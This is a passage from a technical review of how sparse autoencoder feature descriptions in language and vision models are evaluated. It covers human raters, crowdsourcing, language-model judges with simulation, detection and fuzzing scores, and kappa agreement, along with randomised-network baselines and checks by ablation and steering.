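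The raters in these studies ranged from an author of the paper to members of the public. Authors know what to look for, so they rate quickly but are poor judges of their own method. Machine-learning researchers from elsewhere have less at stake, but Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would disagree more than their raters did. The right choice of raters depends on who will use the features. For example, doctors should rate a feature for a lung disease if they will rely on it.

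Paid participants need more checks. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid each $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes. They kept only people who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly and took a normal amount of time. That left 377 people and about 13,400 of the more than 15,000 responses. They paid roughly nine cents per response, so a large study doesn't have to be expensive.

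Blinding should hide anything that could sway raters, including which method, layer and model a feature came from. Mixing the features in random order helps, since raters can sometimes identify a source when they see a batch of features from it. At the end, an assessor can ask raters to guess where some of the features came from. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

With a fixed number of ratings, it is usually better to cover more features than to repeat the same ones, if the aim is to judge a whole dictionary. Suppose accuracy on an intruder test averages 65% and varies between features with a standard deviation of 25 points. Here are two ways to use 800 trials:

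| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 80 features, 10 trials each | 3.1 points |
| 800 features, 1 trial each | 1.7 points |

Repeating trials on the same features does not reduce the chance variation that comes from which features were sampled. Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot study with 80 features per model and ten trials per feature, and then tested many more features with fewer trials on each.

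A single trial per feature can't show which features are good or whether people agree. A sensible compromise is to have most features rated once and a random subset rated by two or more people. For answers such as "yes", "maybe" and "no", an assessor can then report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what would occur by chance.

### Getting reliable answers from a crowd

Crowdsourcing can also test a description across all inputs, not just those that activate the feature most strongly. Raters look at an image and say whether the described concept is present, and the assessor compares their answers with the feature's activations. But nearly all random images lack the concept and don't activate the feature, so most of the ratings are wasted.

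Importance sampling reduces the waste by showing raters the informative images more often and correcting for this afterwards. In an invented collection of 100,000 images, a feature fires on 1,000. A random sample of 200 would contain about two of these. Suppose the assessor instead draws 100 images from the 1,000 and 100 from the other 99,000. Each active image then stands for 10 images, and each inactive one for 990. If raters find the concept in 80 of the active images and one of the inactive ones, the estimates are:

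specificity = 80 / 100 = 80%

sensitivity = 800 / (800 + 990) = 45%

The estimate of specificity is reasonable, but the estimate of sensitivity depends on a single image. Without that image it would be 100%, and with a second one like it, 29%. It therefore helps to look for inactive images that are likely to contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues use a model to guide this choice. In their experiments with vision networks, this reduced the number of inputs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13.

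Rater mistakes also matter most on the inactive images. If a rater wrongly reports the concept in just one of the 100 inactive images, a feature with perfect sensitivity appears to have a sensitivity of 45%. The usual remedy is to collect several ratings per image and take a majority vote, but a majority vote ignores how likely the concept was to be present before anyone rated the image.

Bayes' rule takes that into account. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time, the concept is present in 80% of active images, and it is present in 1% of inactive ones. The probability that the concept is really there is then:

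| Ratings | Active image | Inactive image |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 97% | 8% |
| Two yes, one no | 97% | 8% |
| Three yes | Over 99.9% | 88% |

One "yes" is nearly enough for an active image, but a two-to-one majority for "yes" is still probably wrong for an inactive one. An assessor can therefore save money by interpreting answers differently depending on the image, instead of buying many ratings for every image. Oikarinen and colleagues report that combining ratings with a Bayesian method cuts the number needed per input by a factor of about three. Together with the better choice of images, this makes an evaluation about 40 times cheaper, so a $4,000 study would cost about $100.

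## Using language models as raters

Collecting one human rating for each feature in a dictionary of 34 million would cost about $3 million at nine cents a response, so researchers leave most of the rating for large dictionaries to language models. One model, the explainer, reads excerpts that activate a feature and writes a description. Another, the judge, uses only the description to predict where the feature fires in new text. More accurate predictions earn a higher score. Common scoring methods differ in what the judge must predict.

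### Simulation

In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token. Paulo and colleagues credit the method to Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 in 2023 to describe and score neurons in GPT-2. It has three steps:

1. The judge receives the description and a new text.
2. It predicts a strength for each token, typically a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. The researcher calculates the correlation between the predicted and the measured strengths.

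Here is one sentence for the invented fruit feature, with the predictions that a judge might make from two descriptions:

| | He | peeled | a | mango | and | ate | some | toast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "fruit" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "food" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

"Fruit" gets a correlation of 1 even though the judge predicted too high a strength for "mango", because correlation ignores differences in scale. "Food" gets 0.65 because the judge wrongly predicted that the feature would activate on "toast".

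If the test texts had mentioned no food except fruit, "food" would also have scored 1. This can easily happen, because researchers usually run simulation on texts that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues object that such texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for an SAE feature, and that telling them apart from the rest matters more than predicting exact activation strengths.

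Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation to images. They divided each image into patches, had a model write a caption for each patch, and had the judge predict how strongly each patch activates the feature. The judge is given only the captions, so a clear feature can score badly if the captions leave out the detail it responds to. They also compared the simulation score with statistics that take less compute and that researchers often use to evaluate vision SAEs, such as reconstruction error and sparsity. These statistics didn't correlate with the simulation score or with each other, so they can't replace the score.

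### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the predicted strengths with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right place. For the description "fruit", the questions might be:

| Score | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | He peeled a mango over the sink. | Activates the feature |
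| Detection | She buttered the toast. | Doesn't activate it |
| Fuzzing | He peeled a **mango** over the sink. | Correctly marked |
| Fuzzing | The train **left** at noon. | Wrongly marked |

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50% if half the texts are of each kind. The accuracies given earlier, 72% for descriptions written from the strongest examples and 74% for those written from a wider range, are detection scores.

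Detection doesn't test whether the judge knows which token activates the feature. If the inactive texts are random, "recipes" might score quite well as a description of the fruit feature. Fuzzing has the opposite weakness, because a description can score well by naming the right kind of token even if it leaves out the context. One feature of Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its description mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, since the judge could recognise the marked verbs. But most English texts contain such a verb, so the description did little to help the judge decide which texts activate the feature, and it scored only 0.43 on detection.

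Another feature, which responds to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text to pass the fuzzing test, but in simulation it had to predict which parts of the address the feature fires on.

Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores correlated at 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores, but simulation and detection scores correlated at only 0.44. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. For example, a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the description needs more detail about the context.

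The scores also differ in cost. With 100 texts per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimated:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

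The all-at-once method reads the predictions from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens in its prompt. The companies behind the leading closed models did not provide these probabilities, so using one of those models required the token-by-token method, which cost more than 30 times as much as detection. The prices are now out of date, but the ratios mostly reflect the number of tokens, which hasn't changed.

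### Bad descriptions of good features

A judge knows the feature only through its description, so a low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the explainer missed it. The choice of explainer makes a large difference. Puri and colleagues had six models describe features from one layer of GemmaScope. On their measure of whether strong activations are exclusive to the described concept, descriptions by Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.35 and those by GPT-4o averaged 0.73.

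Their evaluation system, FADE, tries to locate the fault by measuring several things separately. A fourth measure, faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on the output. The other three concern what activates it:

- **Clarity**: a model writes new texts that fit the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness**: a model grades real texts by whether they contain the concept, and the researchers check whether those that do activate the feature more strongly than those that don't.
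- **Purity**: using the same graded texts, the researchers check whether the strongest activations all belong to the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula:

score = | 2 × P(text with the concept activates the feature more strongly) − 1 |

Clarity is 0.8 if a text written to fit the description activates the feature more strongly than a random text in 90% of pairs, and 0 if it does so in half of them. Purity is the average precision, described earlier for *Semantic Regexes*.

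Different faults produce different patterns:

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The description is close but not precise enough |
| Low purity, but the description fits the main meaning | The feature also responds to something else |
| Low responsiveness and purity | The description is too broad |

The feature for "under someone's belt", described as "belt", has the first pattern, which was more common among SAE features than among neurons. SAE features had lower average clarity than neurons in the same model (0.57 versus 0.67), but higher responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues conclude that SAE features are more monosemantic but harder to describe precisely.

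The second pattern is ambiguous. If a feature responds to citations and Korean text, the description "citations" will have low purity, but "citations or Korean text" could get full marks on all three measures. Puri and colleagues allow this because FADE tests how well a description fits a feature, not whether the feature has a single meaning. An assessor who wants to know whether a feature is monosemantic therefore has to read the description as well as the scores.

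In FADE, Puri and colleagues also examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions came from an explainer trained to produce high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Training an explainer on a score can evidently raise that score without making the descriptions better in other respects.

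The choice of score can reverse a comparison between dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues found higher scores in SAEs with more features, while Puri and colleagues found that average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the number of features rose from 16,000 to 65,000. One possible reason is that larger dictionaries have narrower features. Text that activates a narrow feature is easy to tell apart from random text, which would raise detection and fuzzing scores, but it is hard to write new text that activates the feature, which would lower clarity.

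### How closely models match people

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. People read about 700 texts and rated how well the description fitted each one, on a scale from 1 to 4. The correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With 81 descriptions, each figure could easily be off by 0.1, so the order of the three is uncertain. Using a small model to measure the similarity between the description and each text takes much less compute, but the correlation was only 0.32.

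Agreement was closer on the intruder test, where people and models do the same task. On 56 features, Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.84 between human accuracy and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 0.85 when comparing only how the features ranked. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.77 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.64. The smallest model was right 27% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing, so its scores contain little information about any feature.

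Most features scored higher with people than with Claude. This is reassuring, because a model that outperformed people might be using patterns they can't see, and its scores would then overstate how interpretable the features are to humans. But because of this gap, a model's accuracy shouldn't be used to estimate human accuracy, even if models and people rank features similarly.

A language model can agree with people on nearly all individual predictions and still score features differently. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge for the description scores in their comparison of SAEs, and checked it against three people. Each person read active excerpts for 30 features, wrote their own descriptions, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate each feature. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between human and model scores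 for the features was 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

A language model judge can agree with human annotators on most predictions and still rank features differently. Each annotator made 450 predictions, so a 97.3% match leaves about 12 differences. But the average score in the paper's main comparison was about 0.92 for both kinds of SAE in the check, or roughly one mistake in 15 predictions. When most features have nearly the same score, one different answer can move a feature far up or down the ranking. The judge is therefore a good substitute for people when estimating the average score for a whole SAE, but less reliable for deciding which features are best.

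Many of the predictions were also easy. In the published example, the feature responds to words for round shapes. Nine of the 15 test texts contain neither "round" nor "circular", so almost any two raters would agree on those nine.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

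Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each gave their usual share of "yes" and "no" answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A study of personality features shows how much difference the correction can make. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features that control traits such as extraversion in an 8-billion-parameter language model. They turned each of 723 candidate features up and down, and a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, judged whether the outputs changed in the expected way. Three psychologists judged the same candidates independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The published totals give this table:

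| | Psychologists accept | Psychologists reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejects | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The model and the psychologists agree on 103 + 402 = 505 candidates, or 70%. The model accepts 39.6% of the candidates and the psychologists accept 19.1%, so chance agreement is:

0.396 × 0.191 + 0.604 × 0.809 = 0.565

Kappa is therefore (0.698 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or about 0.31. A judge that rejected every candidate would have agreed with the psychologists 81% of the time, more often than the model did, but its kappa would be 0.

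Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model accepted 103 of the 138 features that the psychologists accepted, or 75%. But the psychologists confirmed only 103 of the model's 286 choices, or 36%. Before their discussion, the psychologists agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.74 (in a version of the measure for three or more raters), so the task wasn't hopelessly subjective. The model was still useful for a first selection, because people who checked only the 286 candidates it accepted would have had 60% less to read, though they would have missed a quarter of the valid features. Zhang and colleagues chose a similar division of labour, in which a psychologist reviews the model's labels and a panel settles uncertain cases.

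Other studies, which used different tasks, found closer agreement. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged the descriptions of 40 features. They agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions, with a kappa of 0.83, and the automated score matched each of them on more than 92%. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted features into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two annotators checked a sample. The overall kappa was 0.81, but it fell to 0.58 for the leftover category, which includes uninterpretable features. The annotators also relabeled 11% of the features GPT-4 had called semantic.

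Kappa depends on which features the raters see. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 between a language model and an automatic classifier. But the sample contained only features that passed all three of the classifier's thresholds or failed all three, which excluded the borderline cases where disagreement is most likely. The comparison also included no human raters, so it can't show that the model's judgments match human ones.

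Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If two raters agree on 90% of features and each says "yes" to half, kappa is 0.80. If each says "yes" to only a tenth, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. Readers can use a table of counts like the one above to calculate kappa and other measures, such as the share of the model's choices that people confirm.

### Networks that have learned nothing

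Even a judge that agreed perfectly with people would leave a more basic problem. A description can fit a feature well although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on the trained and random Pythia models from their entropy measurements. They randomised the models in three ways:

- They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
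- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input.
- They used the model's own starting weights, from before any training.

Llama 3.1 70B then described and scored 100 features from each SAE. In many comparisons, the randomised networks got fuzzing scores similar to those of the trained networks. For the largest model, the results overlapped almost completely. Scores were close to chance for the control described earlier, in which each token gets new random numbers every time it appears, so the judge was not approving everything.

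The similarity persisted in further tests. Heap and colleagues retested two models, training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and got much the same results. On Pythia-1B, they also trained SAEs with very few features, only four of them active on each token. These SAEs reconstructed the model's activity much less accurately, but their description scores barely changed.

One of the random features shows how this can happen. It fires on the word "small", and its description begins "Adjectives describing size". In a fuzzing test, the judge sees "small" correctly marked in some texts and unrelated tokens marked in others. The judge can get every answer right even though the description wrongly predicts that the feature also fires on "large" and "tiny". Near misses containing "large" or "tiny" would expose the error.

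The score isn't wrong about such a feature, which does respond to something a person can state. The mistake would be to treat the score as evidence that training created the feature. Random weights can preserve much of the structure that an SAE looks for. If the activity is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a weight matrix W gives:

W × Σ (strength × direction) = Σ (strength × (W × direction))

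The strengths stay the same and only the directions change, so an SAE can still find a sparse description. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, which this equation leaves out. Heap and colleagues tested the effect of these steps by passing word vectors through a small random network. The SAEs then needed less total activation for a given accuracy, so random layers may add to the apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. The researchers don't know which effect matters more in large models.

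### Why a one-layer model gave a different result

Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a version with shuffled weights. This is compatible with Heap and colleagues' results because the gap in scores between trained and randomised models seems to depend on model size. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

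The size of the dictionary may explain part of this. Heap and colleagues used 64 features for each number in a token's list, which gives about 33,000 features for the smallest Pythia model and 262,000 for the largest. An SAE with that many features can give each common word its own, whereas a smaller one may have to use one feature for several words, which need not have anything in common in a random network. Heap and colleagues make a similar suggestion but did not test it separately from model size.

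The two studies also used different methods. Bricken and colleagues had the judge predict activation strengths, which is harder than recognising marked words. They also took features from the MLP, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, where the original token's embedding remains part of the sum. This should make single-word features easy to find even if every layer is random. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

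The features of large trained networks may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more from a trained network than from a random one. Their result concerns average scores, which can be equal even if one network has only word detectors and the other also has features for abstract concepts. Their entropy measurements suggested this kind of difference.

### Which baselines to report

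A score of 0.80 means little without something to compare it with. Several baselines are possible, and each rules out a different explanation:

| Baseline | What it means if the score is just as high |
|---|---|
| Descriptions assigned to the wrong features | The judge doesn't need the description |
| An untrained SAE on the trained network | Training the SAE didn't help |
| An SAE trained on a randomised network | The score doesn't depend on what the network learned |
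| Neurons in the trained network | The SAE is no easier to describe than the original units |

Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing accuracy of 0.76 for the trained SAE, compared with 0.55 for an untrained SAE and 0.51 for random descriptions. These large gaps don't answer the objection from randomised networks, because the language model was trained in every case. An assessor should therefore also report scores for a randomised network and for neurons as comparisons.

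The randomised network should have weights of about the same size as the trained one. Heap and colleagues found that networks randomised this way resembled the trained model more closely on several other measures than the untrained starting weights did, so they are the stricter baseline. The SAE on the randomised network should have the same number of features and the same sparsity as the original SAE, and the explainer, judge and texts should not change.

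Results from one kind of data may not carry over to another, so a baseline measured on English text can't replace one measured on chess games or protein sequences. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest this is because concepts in language tend to come with particular, fairly rare words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) need not be rare or tied to a simple input.

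Neurons are active on far more tokens than SAE features are, so comparing the two requires some care. Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token. This made neurons easier to describe, but they still scored well below SAE features. Including this version in the comparison ensures that SAE features don't score higher merely because they fire less often.

Suppose an SAE scores 0.80 on fuzzing, the same kind of SAE on a randomised network scores 0.77, and neurons score 0.62. The features are clearly easier to describe than neurons, but most of that advantage appears even when the network has learned nothing. The 0.03 gap between the two SAEs could be chance. In the data from Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14 across features. With that much variation, an assessor would need about 340 features from each network to have an 80%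 chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03, so the samples of 100 that Heap and colleagues used could miss it.

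## Checking the description against the feature's effects

A feature can fire exactly where its description predicts and still have no effect on the model's output. Some of the activity that an SAE learns from is left over from the input. Suppose the activity at each token records whether the word began with a capital letter, but no later layer uses this information. An SAE could learn a capital-letter feature with perfect specificity and sensitivity, and removing it would not change the model's output.

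A feature's effects on later layers are separate evidence for checking its description. Bricken and colleagues point out that the SAE is not trained on these effects. If a description written from excerpts also predicts what the feature does to the output, the match must come from the model, not just from a pattern in the data. An assessor can look for a match by reading which tokens the feature promotes, removing the feature, or steering with it.

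### Reading the promoted tokens

For the Arabic feature, most of the token scores calculated from the output weights cluster around zero. A small separate group scores much higher and seems to consist of Arabic characters and the partial-character tokens that help form them.

To test many features this way, Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude model descriptions based only on where each feature fires and asked it whether the feature should promote a given token. Half of the tokens were among those the feature promotes most, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming Claude guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew 48% of the answers for features and 16% for neurons. The feature descriptions therefore predict the output much better than the neuron descriptions do, but Claude would still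 have had to guess about half of the answers.

Promoted tokens can make the model seem to use a feature more than it does. The scores may be too small to matter, even after being multiplied by the feature's strength. A score of 0.01 at a strength of 4 raises a token's odds by only 4%. Other features may also make the promoted tokens extremely unlikely whenever this one fires. A score of 0.5 at a strength of 4 multiplies the odds by about 7, but a token with odds of one in a million will still almost never appear. The calculation also only approximates the model's normalisation step. Bricken and colleagues checked for these problems by removing and steering features, and concluded that they didn't arise in practice.

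*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* describes features from the weights alone. One calculation finds the tokens a feature promotes. A second finds the tokens that should activate it, by comparing the model's input embeddings with the weights the SAE uses to compute the feature's strength. A feature passes if its ten highest-scoring tokens resemble each other in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. For example, one feature that passes promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

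On the output side, an average of 24% of features pass in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, which the researchers set at the median of one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, looser cut-offs at the 25th percentile raise the share to 50%, and stricter ones at the 75th lower it to 10%. The pattern across layers changes much less. A feature that fails may still have an output that can be described. For example, a feature that promotes the names of holiday resorts might fail because the names are spelled differently.

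### Removing the feature

Ablation, which means removing a feature, measures the feature's effect on real text. The assessor runs the model up to the SAE's layer, subtracts the feature's strength times its direction from the activations, and runs the remaining layers. If a token becomes less likely, the feature was helping to predict it.

When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature from Arabic text, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop. The effect was larger where the feature had been more active. Removing a feature can also show whether an odd activation is a mistake. The DNA feature fires on the punctuation in 5'-TCT, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, so the activation was useful.

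The most active features often aren't the ones with the largest effects on a model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They removed each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th.

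They then changed the question to ask about the team's biggest rival. The features for Kobe Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect. This is good evidence that the features contribute to particular answers and aren't just related to the subject. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. They found that with other comparison tokens, the important features sometimes concerned trivia questions or places in general.

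Removing features one at a time requires a separate run for each. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the preference for "Sacramento" changes as each number in the activity changes:

attribution = strength × (gradient · direction)

Attribution estimates every feature's effect with one gradient calculation. In the case studies by Templeton and colleagues, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects, so attribution works well for choosing which features to remove.

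Ablation also needs a comparison, since removing anything from the activity may change the output a little. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* pairs each feature that passed the weight-based test with one that failed it, has a direction of about the same length, and is active at the same position. Removing the feature that passed changed the raw score of the token it promotes most by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing its partner changed the same token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13.

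This supports the predictions from the weights, but the comparison favours the features that passed. Each was at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active, so the experiment may have removed much more activity for the feature than for its partner. There was also no particular reason to expect the partner to promote the measured token. Matching each feature and its partner on activation strength as well as direction would make the test fairer.

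A small effect doesn't prove that a feature is unused. If two features promote the same token, the second may make up for the loss of the first. A feature can also influence which positions later attention steps attend to without promoting any recognisable token, so an assessor who checks only the next token could miss its role. The same paper identifies features of this kind from the weights and confirms that removing them changes attention in the next layer far more than removing their partners does.

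Researchers can also test a whole dictionary by replacing the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues found that doing this with the 4,096-feature dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text. This figure includes features nobody can interpret, so it doesn't mean people understand 79% of what the MLP does.

### Steering

Steering works in the opposite direction. The researcher sets a feature to a chosen strength, often on a text where it would normally be off, and watches how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues express the strength as a multiple of the highest activation they had observed:

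| Feature | Strength | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 × maximum | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Code error | 3 × maximum | Produced an invented error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 × maximum | Ignored a real error and gave the result that correct code would have produced |
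| Addition | 5 × maximum | Said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, the sum |

The descriptions came from texts where the features fire, but most of these experiments used texts where they don't, so the matches are a real test of the descriptions. The addition result is especially informative because it is specific. We have no obvious reason to expect that a feature for arithmetic in general, or for plus signs, would turn a product into a sum.

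The code-error results show that the feature can influence how the model treats errors as well as respond to them, which the input tests could not establish. When the researchers added a prompt for another line of code and again set the feature to a strongly negative strength, the model rewrote the program without the bug. They caution that this behaviour depends on details of the prompt.

### Unnatural strengths and changes of style

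If a feature usually fires at a quarter of its maximum, setting it to ten times the maximum makes it 40 times stronger than usual. Negative strengths never occur naturally, because the SAE replaces negative results with zero. Setting a feature to either kind of value therefore gives later layers activity unlike anything they normally process. The Golden Gate experiment shows what the feature can make the model do, but not how much the feature contributes when someone mentions the bridge in passing.

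Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about a feature for hatred and slurs. Setting it to 20 times its maximum activation made the model write racist text, but they say this doesn't mean the model would do so in normal operation. Testing several strengths, including some within the natural range, would show whether an effect appears gradually or only at extreme strengths. Steering with other features at comparable strengths would show whether the effect is specific to the feature.

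Steering can also change the style of a text in a way that resembles a deeper effect. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that detects the word "wait". Turning it up can make the model write "wait" more often and so change what comes next, even if the feature has nothing to do with backtracking. The model might then check its work and get more answers right because its text now contains a cue to do so.

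They ran a small steering test on three of their candidate reasoning features. For each feature, they added twice its maximum activation to the activity of Gemma 3 12B. They then measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Feature steered | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
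| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved accuracy. Ma and colleagues describe the results as minimal changes or declines, although a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. At this strength, the model probably often failed to give a usable answer, so the fall is weak evidence about whether the feature represents reasoning.

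Ma and colleagues give the test little weight for a different reason. They cite earlier work in which simple changes to wording substantially improved scores on these benchmarks without engaging reasoning mechanisms. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show whether a feature represents reasoning, and an improvement wouldn't have either. The test also covers only three features in one layer, at a single strength.

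### Separate descriptions for input and output

A feature can respond to one thing and promote another. For example, the "pone" feature fires on a journal abbreviation and promotes a full stop. An assessor who expects the two to match will think such a feature fails the output check, even though both are easy to describe.

*From Input to Output* introduces a language-model agent called DAFI that writes three descriptions: what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. To test the input description, it writes texts that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't. For the output, it amplifies the feature in texts where it fires and records which tokens become more or less likely. The output description then gets a score:

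output score = (increases covered − decreases wrongly covered) / all increases

Suppose a feature raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. The description "adjectives" covers the same increases but also includes "fierce", which the feature lowers, so it scores 0.67.

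The agent revises descriptions that score badly, for up to ten rounds. The share of 250 features whose three descriptions all passed rose from 8% to 80%. Because the agent can see the scores while revising, the 80% is not an independent test result. A second language model agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions on output descriptions and 80% of those on the connections.

For 215 features, the input and output descriptions both passed. The paper sorts them into three groups:

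| Relation | Share | Input | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The last two groups make up 70.7% of the features. The boundary between the first two depends on how broadly one defines a meaning. For example, someone who described the second feature as "travel" could count tourism and holiday destinations as one concept.

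The human validation on 40 features shows the same uncertainty. The two researchers saw neither the automated scores nor each other's answers. Their ratings of how plausible the connections were correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.81 and 0.78 with the automated score. But when they sorted the features into the three groups, they agreed on only 70%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58. The ratings support the agent's accounts of individual features better than the exact figure of 70.7%.

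The weights of Llama 3.1 8B also point to a difference between input and output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports that many features in the model's early layers respond to recognisable groups of tokens, but almost none promote such a group. In the final layer, more than half of the features promote a recognisable group, while almost none respond to one. Gemma 2 does not show this difference, probably because it uses the same embeddings for input and output tokens, whereas Llama uses separate ones. Examining only inputs or only outputs would therefore give a misleading picture of Llama's early or late layers.

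### Whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering

If a good description meant that a feature was good for steering, researchers could choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability score. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

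The interpretability score is a language model's average accuracy on detection. For the steering score, a language model gives the steered output three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for expressing the described concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. This prevents a feature from scoring well by making the model repeat one word.

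The two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there are no ties, this correlation equals the share of SAE pairs that have the same order on both scores minus the share that have opposite orders. A value of 0.298 therefore means that the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The relation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. At about 520, the correlation was −0.22, which could easily be due to chance because there were only 15 SAEs at each level.

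Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little effect on the output were obscuring the relation between interpretability and steering scores. They amplified each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed, and selected the features that produced large changes. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. But their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.22), which means that the two measures put about 54% of pairs in the same order.

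They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. But the interpretability score still described the SAE as a whole and not the selected features, so the data support only the narrower claim that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor guide to how well its best steering features work. This leaves open whether clearly interpretable features steer worse than obscure ones.

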